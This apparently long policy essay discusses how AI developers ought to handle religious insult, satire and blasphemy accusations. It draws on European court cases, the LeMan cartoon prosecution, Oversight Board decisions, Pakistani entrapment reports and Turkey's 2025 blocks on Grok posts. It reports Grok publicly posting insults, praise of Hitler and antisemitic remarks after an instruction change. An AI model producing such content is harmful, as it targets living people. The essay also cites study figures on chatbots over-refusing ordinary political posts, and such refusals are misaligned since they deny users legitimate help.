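The three dissenting judges in the *Liebeskonzil* case answered that the Convention contains no right to protection of religious feelings. They added that officials should not decide which speech helps "progress", because officials will apply their own idea of it. But the judges accepted some limits on violent and abusive attacks on a religious group's reputation, which is close to the distinction between criticizing a religion and attacking its followers.

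The majority's point about local conditions awkwardly implies that the more dominant a religion is, the stronger its claim to protection from insult. Local conditions can also change. A theater in Innsbruck staged the original play in 1992, and prosecutors dropped the complaints against it.

The standard is also hard to predict. In *Case of Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), a pop singer had been convicted for joking in an interview that the Bible's authors were drunk and high. This time the Court found a violation of free expression, by six votes to one, according to Law & Religion UK's *Religion and Article 10 again*. Virgili (2022), in *Rabczewska v. Poland and blasphemy before the ECtHR*, treats the two results as another example of the Court's inconsistency. One can partly reconcile them, because the Austrian speaker presented her claims as information and tied them to how Muslims behave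 today, while the singer made a flippant remark about ancient writers. Still, neither woman could easily have predicted how the Court would rule.

Other European bodies disagree with the Court's approach, and the E.S. judgment quotes two of them. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly opposes making blasphemy a crime. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council on legal matters, considers criminal penalties inappropriate for insults to religious feelings that don't incite hatred.

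The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a clearer way to divide these cases in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He distinguishes offense, which is a feeling such as shock, hurt or anger, from dignity, which is a person's standing as an ordinary member of society who can expect to work, shop and send children to school on the same terms as everyone else. A poster that calls Muslims terrorists and tells them to leave attacks that standing, even if a particular Muslim isn't upset by it. A cartoon of Muhammad may cause far more pain without lowering Muslims' standing. Waldron, who defends laws against hate speech, thinks the law should protect dignity but should not try to protect people from offense.

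Poland's Constitutional Court rejected that separation in the singer's case. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that deliberately insulting an object of worship also harms believers' personal dignity. Someone whose faith shapes every part of their life may well experience an insult to it as an insult to them.

But the Polish argument would also rule out ridicule of political causes and nations, because people build their lives around those too. Nor does it resolve cases where two faiths insult each other simply by stating their beliefs. Waldron's question is more useful for a policy because a reviewer can answer it from the text: would a reader who believed the statement conclude that the religion's followers deserve worse treatment than other people? A reader who believed that the Bible's authors were drunk would conclude only that the Bible is unreliable.

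The European judgments carry even less weight for an AI developer than for a government. The Court held only that Austria was allowed to seize a film and impose a fine, not that other countries had to do the same. It deferred to Austria because of local knowledge that a company serving the whole world lacks.

### The LeMan cartoon

A dispute in Turkey turned violent before anyone had settled what the cartoon behind it was targeting. On June 26, 2025, the satirical magazine *LeMan* published a drawing by Doğan Pehlevan in which two dead men with wings greet each other above a bombed city, one introducing himself as Muhammad and the other as Moses. Four days later the drawing spread on social media, and a crowd attacked the magazine's building, as Altunok recounts in *Court rules for release of cartoonist Doğan Pehlevan in LeMan case*.

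The magazine denied that it had drawn the Prophet. In a statement quoted in Proto Thema's *Arrests of journalists and cartoonists of a magazine in Turkey* (2025), it said that the character was a Muslim killed by Israel and that 200 million people are named Muhammad. Pehlevan later told the court that the two common names stood for Muslims and Jews, who could be brothers after death. President Erdoğan called the cartoon a "vile provocation", according to FIRE's *Turkish police arrested magazine staff over Muhammad cartoon*.

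The police detained Pehlevan and several colleagues. The authorities pulled the issue from newsstands, and a court blocked the magazine's website and X account in Turkey, according to CPJ's *Satirical Turkish weekly LeMan targeted over Muhammad cartoon* (2025). Pehlevan spent more than four months in jail before his release in November 2025.

Prosecutors opened the investigation because the drawing "openly disparages religious values", according to DW. They later indicted six people for inciting the public to hatred and hostility, which carries up to four and a half years in prison, according to CPJ's *Doğan Pehlevan*. The accusation had moved from offense to incitement over the same drawing. Pehlevan's lawyer argued that the case file contained no evidence of incitement.

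Courts have not yet decided the case. In May 2026 a man asked to join it as a complainant, but the judges refused because the alleged crime had not directly harmed him, as Pelek reports in *Man who sought complainant status in Charlie Hebdo trial*. In October they adjourned until February 2, 2027, because paperwork was outstanding, according to Cartooning for Peace's *Alerte Turquie* (2026). Also in October, a different court gave Pehlevan a suspended sentence of more than 11 months for insulting the president in posts from an X account he denies owning. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *LeMan cartoonist gets suspended sentence for insulting Erdoğan* (2026) describes that prosecution as separate from the cartoon case.

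Altunok writes that the authorities took no action against the people who attacked the building. But at least one protester, Alper Kaan Aykut, is on trial over a speech he gave while protesting against the magazine, according to Kaya (2026) in *Leman protestosuna katıldığı için yargılanıyor! Çağlayan Adliyesi'nde Müslümanlardan büyük destek*.

*LeMan*'s explanation is plausible, but the character could also be the Prophet, since two winged men called Muhammad and Moses, meeting in the sky, will remind many people of prophets. The answer hardly affects how to classify the cartoon, because neither reading supports a charge of incitement. If the character is an ordinary man, the cartoon is about a war. If he is the Prophet, the drawing depicts a sacred figure, which many Muslims find deeply offensive, but it contains nothing hostile to Muslims.

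The cartoon suggests two mistakes a model could make. A filter that blocks any request combining "cartoon" and "Muhammad" would block this one, along with drawings of millions of living men named Muhammad. A model could also repeat the accusation as fact when someone asks about the case, because some news coverage did. DW's report refers to "a cartoon depicting the Prophet Muhammad", but the magazine has always denied that the cartoon depicts him. An accurate answer would give both versions and say who holds each.

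### Where the line blurs

Sometimes a speaker insults a religion's founder in order to insult its followers. The Austrian courts disagreed about whether the speaker in the seminar case had done this. Prosecutors first charged her with inciting hatred, but the trial court convicted her only of disparaging religious doctrines. It found no proof that she had meant to decry all Muslims, and said she was criticizing people who imitate a role model without reflection. The appeal court found that the same statements were intended to deride Muslims. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) lists the case under public incitement to violence or hatred in *Austria / European Court of Human Rights / E.S. v. Austria* (2019), although she was not convicted of that crime.

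The speaker's wording explains some of the disagreement. In one passage she said that a Muslim man's highest commandment was to imitate Muhammad, and that Muslims therefore come into conflict with democracy. This ties a claim about Muhammad to a claim about Muslims today. A reviewer can look for signs of such a link, such as words like "that's why they all", a supposed duty to copy the founder's worst acts, or a demand about how to treat believers. Without such a link, a harsh judgment of a founder is criticism of the founder rather than an attack on followers.

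Where the words will appear can also turn criticism of a religion into an attack on its followers. A user who wants a poem mocking Muhammad for a satirical magazine is asking for religious satire. If the user plans to put the same poem on leaflets for the doors of Muslim families, it targets those families, whatever its content. The user often won't say where the poem will appear, and a model shouldn't treat the request as one for leaflets unless something in the conversation suggests it.

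Religion and ethnicity overlap for some groups. Many Jews don't practice Judaism, and Britain's highest court ruled in 1983 that Sikhs count as an ethnic group under the law against racial discrimination. People can therefore name a religion when they mean an ethnic group. "Judaism controls the banks" names a religion but repeats an old accusation against Jews. Article 20 covers both racial and religious hatred, so applying it doesn't require deciding which kind this is.

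A false claim about a religion's doctrine can also be an attack on its followers. For centuries Christians accused Jews of needing the blood of Christian children for their rituals. The accusation sounds like a statement about religious practice, but it charges living people with murder, and mobs killed Jews because of it. So when a user claims that a religion commands its members to harm outsiders, the model should check whether the claim is true before treating it as criticism of doctrine. It should still fully answer questions about what a real scriptural passage on warfare means and how believers interpret it today.

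A policy can also protect too much by treating criticism of bishops, imams or religious organizations as an attack on followers. General Comment 34 specifically protects criticism of religious leaders. An article accusing a diocese of hiding child abuse is about an institution and its officials. Unflattering statements about believers are not always attacks either. A survey finding that members of a church hold unpopular views, for example, is information about them.

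### Three sentences about one religion

Suppose a user asks a model to help with a blog post about Mormonism, and wants it to argue for these three sentences:

1. "The Book of Mormon's history of ancient America is fiction."
2. "Joseph Smith was a con man who invented a religion to get money and wives."
3. "Mormons are con artists, and schools should refuse to hire them."

The model should write the first sentence without softening it. Whether Israelites sailed to the Americas, as the Book of Mormon describes, is a historical question, and the evidence is strongly against it. Some Mormons will find the sentence painful, but it does not affect their standing as citizens.

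The model should write the second as well. Followers revere Smith, who founded the religion in 1830, and the sentence insults him. But historians and former members have long made the same argument, and some facts support it: Smith faced a court in 1826 over his work as a treasure seeker, and later married more than thirty women. His motives are a matter of opinion, so a good version would argue for the claim and keep the facts accurate. An Austrian court might call this gratuitously offensive, which the model should consider for users in Austria, but it's a poor reason to refuse everyone else.

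The model should decline to argue for the third. The sentence portrays a whole group as criminal and then calls for discrimination against its members, which is the kind of harm Article 20 names. Mormons have some reason to take such language seriously, since the governor of Missouri ordered in 1838 that they be "exterminated or driven from the State". One blog post would probably not meet the Rabat test for criminal punishment. But a refusal harms the user far less than a prison sentence would, so a developer can reasonably set a lower threshold for refusal than a court would for conviction.

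The model can still help with a related subject, such as the church's finances or its treatment of people who leave. It can also explain the third sentence to a student who found it in an old newspaper, because the student isn't asking anyone to believe it. If the user adds "and his followers are just like him" to the second sentence, the model should drop those words and keep the rest.

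## Judging the risk of violence

A developer may worry that someone will get hurt even when a request targets only a doctrine or a religion's founder. How much that worry should count depends on who would commit the violence. Incitement endangers the people it targets. If a joke about a prophet leads to violence, the attackers are people who object to the joke, and the victims may be its author, its publisher or someone who never heard it.

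### How offense turns into violence

Insults to religion are common online, and very few lead to violence. Violence usually follows only after someone singles out one item, translates or explains it for people who would never have come across it, broadcasts it and organizes a crowd. The Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed its cartoons of Muhammad in September 2005, but the deadly protests came in early 2006, after Danish imams toured the Middle East with a dossier that included pictures the paper never printed. The 2012 video went through much the same steps.

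*Regulating “Hate Spin”*, by the media scholar Cherian George (2016), argues that large and sustained outbursts of this kind are more likely than not to be deliberate. George uses "hate spin" for a political strategy that combines vilifying another group (incitement) with working up indignation at something that group has supposedly said or done (offense-taking). Both rally supporters and put pressure on opponents, but incitement harms the people whom the words attack, while in offense-taking the group that complains of an insult becomes the aggressor.

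One of George's cases suggests that a text's content can matter little to whether it provokes violence. In 2005 Delhi University put an essay by the literary scholar A. K. Ramanujan on a reading list. The essay correctly pointed out that the Ramayana, a Hindu epic, exists in many versions, and a model checking it for insults would have found none. Ramanujan also had a reputation for loving the epic. Hindu nationalist activists later decided that the essay was offensive. Their campaign included a lawsuit and physical violence against the head of the history department, and the university eventually dropped the essay because some readers might take offense.

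In *The Power of Offline Community Building to Combat Hate and Polarization* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025), George adds that offense-taking is useful even to politicians who could get away with open hate speech, because most people don't like to think of themselves as aggressors. Indignation lets them attack someone while feeling they are defending themselves.

George's account leaves some violence unexplained. He accepts that small provocations may draw an instinctive reaction, and some mobs form too quickly for much planning. In February 2024 a crowd gathered around a restaurant in Pakistan because people had mistaken the print on a woman's dress for verses of the Quran, and the police had to rescue her. The men who murdered the *Charlie Hebdo* cartoonists acted without a crowd. George also says more about leaders than followers. An organizer needs an audience that already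 cares, and George doesn't explain why one campaign draws large crowds and another doesn't. He draws mainly on well-known networks in India and the United States, so we can't tell from his cases how often anger spreads without such a network.

Still, the sequence of events is useful to a developer because a model would usually answer before anyone selects, translates or broadcasts the text, as with the 2012 video. If the model refused everything a campaigner might later pick, it would have to refuse Ramanujan's essay too.

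### The heckler's veto

The main argument against a heckler's veto, the suppression of lawful speech because others threaten violence or disorder, is that it gives groups an incentive to make such threats. George observes that governments which treat religious offense as a public-order problem often side with the offended, because intolerant groups are more likely to cause disorder than liberals defending free speech. Other groups then copy the tactic. In India, Muslim and Christian leaders were the first to take offense, and Hindu nationalists then demanded the same right. George compares banning offense to fighting arson by putting out every fire, including those in kitchens and kilns.

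Foreseeable deaths still matter, whoever is to blame for them. Someone who could easily prevent a killing has a reason to do so, even if the killer bears nearly all the guilt. Penguin India faced this problem after it published *The Hindus*, by the historian of religion Wendy Doniger, in 2010. A Hindu nationalist educator took the company to court, and in 2014 it agreed to pulp the remaining copies. Penguin blamed India's law against insulting religion. George thinks the company more likely feared for its employees, who were receiving credible threats of mob violence. It is hard to ask a publisher to expose its staff to that risk in order to avoid encouraging more threats.

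A developer that refuses jokes about whichever religion has the most violent defenders shows everyone else that violence can get them the same protection. The argument from foreseeable deaths concerns the case at hand, but a refusal policy applies to many cases, so it should give heavy weight to the incentives it creates across them.

The risk of deaths should change the decision when there is a credible threat to identifiable people and refusing would make them safer. Penguin's case plausibly met both conditions. An ordinary request to a model for a limerick about a prophet doesn't meet either, because nobody has threatened anyone over the poem and the user could write one without help.

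### The Rabat test on two requests

The Rabat test offers a more systematic way to estimate danger. Experts adopted it in the Moroccan capital on October 5, 2012, after four regional workshops, as OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) records. (OHCHR is the UN human rights office.) The test has six factors:

1. **Context:** the social and political conditions when the words spread.
2. **Speaker:** the speaker's position or status, especially with the audience.
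3. **Intent:** whether the speaker means to stir an audience against a target. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text for lawyers, explains that this takes advocacy and incitement, so merely passing material on is not enough.
4. **Content and form:** what the words say, how directly and in what style.
5. **Extent:** how widely the words spread.
6. **Likelihood of harm:** how probable and how imminent it is that someone will act on the words.

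A statement has to meet all six factors to be a crime, according to a summary from ICLRS (2022), a center for law and religion at Brigham Young University. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center calls this "a high threshold". A refusal can have a lower threshold than a conviction, so a developer can use the factors as a checklist without requiring a request to meet them all.

Suppose one user asks a model, in a private chat, for a satirical poem about a prophet. Another asks for a social media post accusing a neighbor, by name, of blasphemy. The table applies each factor to both requests.

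| Factor | Satirical poem about a prophet, in a private chat | Post accusing a named neighbor of blasphemy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Matters little unless the user plans to publish the poem during a crisis | Often decisive, because in some countries such accusations lead to lynchings and death sentences |
| Speaker | One user, usually with no known following | One user, but local people may trust the accuser and know where the neighbor lives |
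| Intent | Usually to amuse or criticize; the poem asks nobody to act against believers | To expose the neighbor to blame, and perhaps to punishment |
| Content and form | Mocks a revered figure | Names a living person and alleges something that a court or a mob may punish with death |
| Extent | One reader, unless the user shares it | Public by design, and easy for strangers to copy |
| Likelihood of harm | Low, since other people would have to publish it, spread it and organize around it | High where mobs act on such accusations, sometimes within hours |

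The accusation is more dangerous on every row, but it might not count as incitement because it may not stir up hatred of any group. The neighbor may well share the accuser's religion. Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights (2024), a state watchdog, surveyed 331 prisoners held on blasphemy charges in late 2023, and 320 of them were Muslims. If a developer told its model to refuse only incitement, the model might therefore write the accusation. The six factors are more useful here for judging how much harm a text could do than for defining everything a model should refuse.

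### Private answers and public posts

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama (2024) argue that two of the factors, the extent of dissemination and the likelihood of harm, seem "more remote" with chatbots than on social media, because generally only the person who asks for a text receives it. They make this argument in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, although their summary makes the claim only about dissemination. They conclude that most limits on hate speech, if any are necessary, should apply at the point of publication.

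That argument works well for the poem, since nobody else can take offense unless the user publishes it. But it assumes that a chatbot's answers are not automatically public, which was reasonable for the six chatbots whose policies Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected in January 2024. It fails for Grok's public replies on X. If someone tags Grok under a neighbor's photo and asks whether the caption is blasphemous, the answer appears publicly beside the neighbor's name as soon as the model writes it. The assumption also fails for an AI agent that has permission to post on a user's behalf. In both cases the model publishes a text by generating it, so it needs the caution that the report would leave to a platform.

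An ordinary chatbot often has some idea of where a text is going, too. Of the 28 prompts that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tried, 18 asked for Facebook posts on controversial subjects such as transgender athletes. The five chatbots they scored complied in 39 percent of those cases on average, compared with 94 percent when the prompt only asked what arguments people make. These models are long out of date, and the refusals were excessive for ordinary political arguments, as they argue. But a model can tell from a request for a "post" that strangers will read the text, which matters when the text accuses somebody.

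Leaving the decision to the publisher also works only if the publisher catches the danger. A private WhatsApp group has no editor, and on Instagram in 2024 Meta's reviewers repeatedly approved a post that they should have removed under Meta's guidance. The Oversight Board's decision on that post is one of three decisions below about how to judge the risk of religious violence. All three concern posts on Meta's platforms, so the lessons for AI models are inferences.

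### A veiled threat

In late October 2020, a user posted a meme in a Facebook group for Indian Muslims. The meme showed a character from a Turkish television series holding a sheathed sword, with Hindi text saying that if a kafir (nonbeliever) spoke against the Prophet, "the sword should be taken out of the sheath." The post included hashtags calling President Emmanuel Macron of France the devil and urging a boycott of French products. It received about 30,000 views.

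*Protest in India against France*, a February 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, concerns a post that Facebook initially left up after two users reported it. Facebook removed the post in early November 2020, after a partner organization warned that it could contribute to violence and Facebook's local policy team agreed that it was potentially threatening. A majority of the Board told Facebook to restore it.

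The majority thought harm was unlikely. The target was broad, the post mentioned no time or place, and the user did not seem to have influence over others. A boycott is a peaceful form of protest, and the Board's research found no reports of violence at the Indian protests against Macron. The majority also held that believers have a right to express offense, just as others have a right to criticize religion.

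A minority of the Board thought the *Charlie Hebdo* killings and the recent beheadings in France made the threat realistic. They believed Facebook should not wait until violence is imminent to remove content that intimidates people who exercise their right to speak.

The majority had better evidence about India. Facebook had cited tensions around a state election in Bihar, but the Board found that the election had passed without violence against people because of their religion. But the minority described a harm that a test for imminent violence can miss, since a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. If they read the meme correctly, its author was trying to impose a heckler's veto.

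Unlike Facebook, a model can write part of what the user wants. It can produce a furious poster that calls for a boycott and compares Macron to the devil, but leave out the line about the sword. It should also allow believers to be as angry as their critics. A policy that permits harsh satire of Islam but treats harsh Muslim replies as threats would repeat the mistake that the majority thought Facebook had made.

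### Footage of a riot

On April 12, 2023, a Hindu procession passed through Sambalpur, a town in the Indian state of Odisha. In a video, a person on a balcony throws a stone at the marchers. The crowd then throws stones at the building, with chants that include "Jai Shri Ram" (hail Lord Ram) and "maro maro" (hit or beat). One person died in the violence around the festival, and rioters reportedly set shops on fire. The state government imposed a curfew and shut down internet services.

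Four days later, police asked Meta to remove a copy of the video. Its caption was meant to raise awareness, which Meta's rules normally allow, but Meta decided the danger outweighed that purpose. It set its matching software to delete every identical video worldwide, indefinitely and regardless of caption. The software deleted a post captioned only "Sambalpur." The post had about 2,000 views, and nobody had shared or reported it.

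The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) upheld the removal of that post. The majority treated the post as a credible call for violence, given the continuing unrest and the spread of similar videos. It also accepted the worldwide deletion because Meta had to act quickly on a very large number of posts. But it said Meta should reconsider the measure once the danger fell, and it would welcome future measures limited to a set period and to places at heightened risk.

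The minority described the video as "depicted incitement," a recording of other people inciting violence, and found no evidence that the user endorsed the chants. They still accepted removing this particular post, because nothing in it suggested news reporting or condemnation and other people were sharing similar material to incite violence. But they rejected deleting it worldwide, arguing that residents in the middle of a riot need to know what is happening and that governments that tolerate such attacks would be glad to see the evidence disappear.

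The minority has the better case on the worldwide deletion. Nobody showed that it reduced the violence, and local and national news had already covered the events widely by the time Meta acted. The majority's argument from scale is even weaker for a language model. Meta's software matched the video and ignored the caption, but a model reads the whole request, so it can distinguish a reporter who wants the chants translated from an activist who wants a caption calling for revenge. A filter that blocked "maro maro" would stop both of them, and also a resident asking what the crowd outside is shouting.

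### When the accusation is the danger

Shortly before Pakistan's election in February 2024, an Instagram user posted a six-second clip of a candidate saying in a speech that "the person after God is Nawaz Sharif," a former prime minister from the same party. The user added text accusing the candidate of "crossing all limits of kufr," or unbelief. The user was claiming to defend Islam, and the post contained no insult to it. Meta later said that without the added text it would have left the video up.

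Three people reported the post the next day, and a human reviewer found that it broke no rules. Three more reports over the following two days led to the same decision. Other users then reported it nine more times, and Meta closed those reports automatically because of the earlier decisions. Five days after the post appeared, a system for detecting content likely to go viral flagged it, and Meta's policy experts removed it. By then the post had about 48,000 views and more than 14,000 shares.

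In *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy* (September 2024), the Oversight Board upheld the removal and used the Rabat factors to explain why. The user was not a public figure and had few followers, which normally suggests low risk. But the account was public, and about 9,000 people had shared the post. The wording clearly accused the candidate, with no sign that the user wanted to debate blasphemy laws. The context mattered most, because people in Pakistan have repeatedly killed others over such accusations. In June 2024, while the Board was considering the case, a crowd dragged a tourist out of a police station, beat him to death and burned his body after someone accused him of desecrating the Quran.

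The Board was less happy with Meta's rule. The company had removed the post under a ban on "outing" members of at-risk groups. Since 2017 its internal guidance had listed people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan as one of those groups, but the public rule didn't mention them. The Board asked for better training for reviewers and a clear public rule against accusing identifiable people of blasphemy in places where blasphemy is a crime or the accusation puts them in danger. In Meta's *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy* (2024), the company promised to mention people accused of blasphemy in its public rules and to provide extra training.

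Nobody has explained why the reviewers kept missing the post. They may have missed it because it looked like ordinary criticism of a politician and was respectful toward Islam. A model could fail in the same way if it was trained to associate the risk of religious violence with rude words about religion. It might refuse to write a mild joke about a prophet but help a user write a pious, well-written accusation that leads to someone being killed.

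The accusation can be dangerous even if it is false. Some people who shared the clip argued that it took the candidate's words out of context, and a 60-second version of the speech gave more context. In its guidance, Meta tells reviewers to ignore whether an allegation has any basis. This is sensible because a mob is unlikely to check whether the allegation is true.

The Board also warned Meta against removing too much. Many posts that use the word "kufr" discuss blasphemy or defend someone against the charge, and voters need to be able to criticize candidates. A model can write that the candidate's praise of Sharif was servile and absurd without alleging a capital crime.

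### Prosecutions and entrapment in Pakistan

Accusers in Pakistan can also use the courts. Section 295-C of the penal code carries a mandatory death sentence for defaming the Prophet Muhammad, and messages on a phone can be enough for a conviction. In March 2024 a court sentenced a 22-year-old student to death for allegedly sending derogatory images on WhatsApp, according to the Oversight Board. In October 2026 a court in Lahore sentenced four men to death for allegedly circulating material on social media, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistani Court sentences 4 Men to Death over 'Blasphemous Content'* (2026).

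The National Commission for Human Rights counted 11 people in prison for blasphemy in 2020, 213 in 2023 and 767 by July 25, 2024. It also reports that mobs and individuals have murdered 89 people over blasphemy.

The commission began an inquiry in October 2023 after complaints that someone was luring young men into committing the crime. Its staff interviewed 301 prisoners, 93 of them in depth, and those in Rawalpindi, Lahore and Karachi gave similar accounts. A woman using a false name befriended a man on Facebook or WhatsApp, drew him into groups that shared pornography and blasphemous images, and persuaded him to pass an image on. She then offered a job, a visa or a relationship and arranged to meet him. When he arrived, private individuals seized him and handed him to the cybercrime unit of the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA).

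Of the 93 prisoners, 83 said a woman using a pseudonym had contacted them, and 87 said someone had asked them to share screenshots of blasphemous images. Sixty-three alleged torture in custody. The commission found that one private organization had initiated almost all of the FIA's cases at the Rawalpindi prison. Prisoners there said investigators had accepted screenshots from the accusers without properly examining the phones or asking who had sent the material first.

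These claims come from people facing the death penalty, who have a strong reason to blame someone else. Prisons also house blasphemy suspects together for their own safety, so the men could have compared stories. But the same women's names and phone numbers came up repeatedly, and some men named in a single complaint came from different areas and had not known one another before their arrests. "The Blasphemy Business," a report by the intelligence branch of the Punjab police, described similar patterns. The FIA told the commission that it follows legal procedures. On balance, the evidence for organized entrapment is strong, although it can't settle any individual case.

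Pakistan's courts have not resolved the question. In July 2025 an Islamabad High Court judge ordered the government to set up an inquiry, noting that about 700 people were accused in online blasphemy cases and that nobody had investigated claims of entrapment, according to The Express Tribune. Dawn's *Commission on blasphemy claims stayed over ‘interference’ fears* (2025) reports that a two-judge bench soon suspended the order, reasoning that an inquiry could interfere with cases before other courts. Worthy News, a Christian outlet, reported in *Pakistan Families Demand Inquiry Into ‘Blasphemy Business Gang’* (2026) that families were still demanding legal action in August 2026.

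Some accusers simply want property. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented people using blasphemy accusations to evict the poor and religious minorities and take their land. George's theory of political strategy doesn't cover these cases, but the method is similar in that the accuser poses as the injured party and lets a mob or a court do the harm.

### Protecting the accused before the doctrine

If a policy can prioritize only one kind of protection, it should protect people accused of blasphemy before it protects doctrines from insult. None of the sources states this as a rule for AI models, but it follows because accusations endanger people more directly than insults to doctrine do. A satirical poem becomes dangerous only if several other people decide to make it so, whereas one sentence of accusation is enough to identify a victim and give others a motive to attack.

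A model should decline to write or polish a post that accuses a named private person of blasphemy or of leaving a religion. It should not rule publicly on whether a named person's statement was blasphemous. It should also refuse to fabricate a screenshot of a chat or to write messages in which an invented woman coaxes a man into forwarding a forbidden image. That last request might not insult any religion, so a filter for blasphemous words would probably miss it.

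The Board limited its recommendation to places where accusations are dangerous. But a model often has no information about where the neighbor lives, and a user in a safe country loses very little by going without the post. Applying the rule to private individuals everywhere is therefore reasonable.

A formal complaint to the police is a harder case, because the user may be asking for help with a legal process. Experts told the Board that an arrest can protect the accused from a mob, but police custody didn't save the tourist in June 2024. Someone who files a complaint under section 295-C is also asking the state to execute a person for speech, so a model should decline to draft one. If the neighbor threw paint at a mosque, the model can help report the vandalism, which is a crime regardless of anyone's religious beliefs.

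Refusing to produce blasphemous material for anyone, even as satire, would hardly slow entrapment schemes like those the men in Karachi described, in which women already had a specific image and needed only to get someone to share it. A blanket refusal could leave other entrappers with less material, and the National Commission for Human Rights itself wants urgent action against blasphemous groups and fake accounts on Facebook. Instead of refusing everyone, a model can look for signs that the user plans to plant the material on someone, and separately warn users whose own requests could put them at legal risk.

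The rule also shouldn't stop a model from discussing cases that are already public. A student can ask what a defendant allegedly wrote, and a journalist can ask for a summary of the evidence. A defense lawyer in Lahore may need the offending message translated word for word, because the client's life could depend on what it says.

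## Answering a government demand

A government may object to a text about religion that a developer considers harmless. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on replies by Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, partly because of insults to the Prophet Muhammad. The replies were already public posts, so X could block them much as YouTube had carried out its geo-blocks in 2012. A government could also demand that a developer prevent its model from giving certain answers in future, which would be much harder to confine to one country.

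### Grok in Turkey

On July 6, 2025, xAI announced a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, the new instructions reportedly allowed politically incorrect statements if arguments supported them and told Grok to treat mainstream media as potentially biased. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI later blamed a separate code update, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and lasted 16 hours, from about 9 a.m. on July 8 to 1 a.m. on July 9 in Turkey. This fits Turkish reports of when the offensive replies appeared.

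Users soon began asking Grok for profanity about public figures, and it replied publicly on X. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025) describes vulgar replies about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. Most coverage mentioned only insults to "religious values", but the prosecutor's statement named "our Prophet". Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* reports that Grok also praised Hitler and described people with common Jewish surnames as "future fascists". Those replies were the more serious failure because they attacked living people.

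Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation into Grok and asked a court for a blocking order. Modern Diplomacy's *Turkey Launches World's First Legal Probe into Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot* (2025) lists the alleged offenses as insulting the president (Article 299 of the penal code), insulting Atatürk's memory (Law 5816) and publicly denigrating religious values (Article 216 of the penal code). They carry up to four years in prison.

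The block had a different legal basis, Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law. That article lets judges block material to protect life and property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. It doesn't mention religious feelings, so the authorities presented the insults as a threat to public order. They had some reason to worry, since a crowd had attacked *LeMan*'s building nine days earlier. But the reports describe only outrage over Grok's replies and no comparable violence.

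Early on July 9, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace approved the request. The best account of its order, decision 2025/8170, is *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association that tracks online blocking. It reports that the order covered 50 posts. X deleted some of them and hid the rest from users in Turkey.

Other reports disagree about how much the court blocked. Bianet first reported a nationwide ban on Grok, while noting that people in Turkey could still use it. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* mentioned only "some content". The confusion probably began when the prosecutor announced an "access ban" without specifying what it covered. Bianet's later article, *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, claims that a separate July order covered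 Grok as a whole but never took effect. İFÖD lists no such order. Either way, Turkey blocked posts but did not cut off the chatbot.

xAI deleted other offensive posts, paused Grok's text replies and announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It later published the new system prompt. These changes applied worldwide and probably had more to do with the antisemitic replies than with Turkey. Still, the Turkish court had listed 50 existing posts, and within days Grok was also working under new rules for future ones.

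Turkey's transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that the government had sent X more than 50 takedown requests and would ban Grok entirely if necessary. He argued that software acts within the limits people give it, so it was "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". One of X's lawyers in Turkey, Gönenç Gürkaynak, wrote that he had never imagined Grok might face criminal prosecution. Later accounts describe more blocking orders but no charges.

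### Later action against AI output

In September 2025, Turkish authorities ordered blocks on the X accounts of Grok and Ask Perplexity, another AI service, again under Article 8/A. X didn't carry out either order. The Grok order would have stopped people in Turkey from tagging the chatbot in posts, but they could still have used the version built into X. Nobody has made the specific reasons public, so the orders may have been unrelated to religion.

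Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports that the Grok account order was still unenforced in August 2026. It also describes four other cases in which Turkish courts blocked a total of 12 Grok posts. Those posts concerned matters such as fake diplomas, stock manipulation and a relative of a deputy minister who allegedly got a civil service job without the required exam. So a legal power that Turkey used against insults to the Prophet also removed answers that embarrassed officials. (The first of these cases dates from February 2025. If that date is right, the July order was not Turkey's first against Grok's posts, as most coverage called it.)

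The July order appears to be the only documented case, through early December 2026, of a government blocking AI output on explicitly religious grounds. Others may exist, because authorities often keep such orders secret. The same Grok update also produced offensive replies in Polish about Pope John Paul II, according to *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*, from Poland's national news agency, PAP. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski promised to complain to the European Commission, but he objected to hate speech and insults against politicians, not to blasphemy.

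Some governments have blocked a whole AI service for reasons other than religious offense. CW Pakistan (2026), a technology magazine, reported that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Pakistan had announced no formal move against Grok by then, according to ProPakistani's *Is Pakistan Considering Restrictions on GROK?* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia also had *Innocence of Muslims* blocked locally in 2012, so it would not be surprising if either made a religious demand about a chatbot.

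### Existing posts and future answers

Each of the 50 posts had fixed wording and its own web address. X could check a post against the court's list, hide it in Turkey and leave it up elsewhere.

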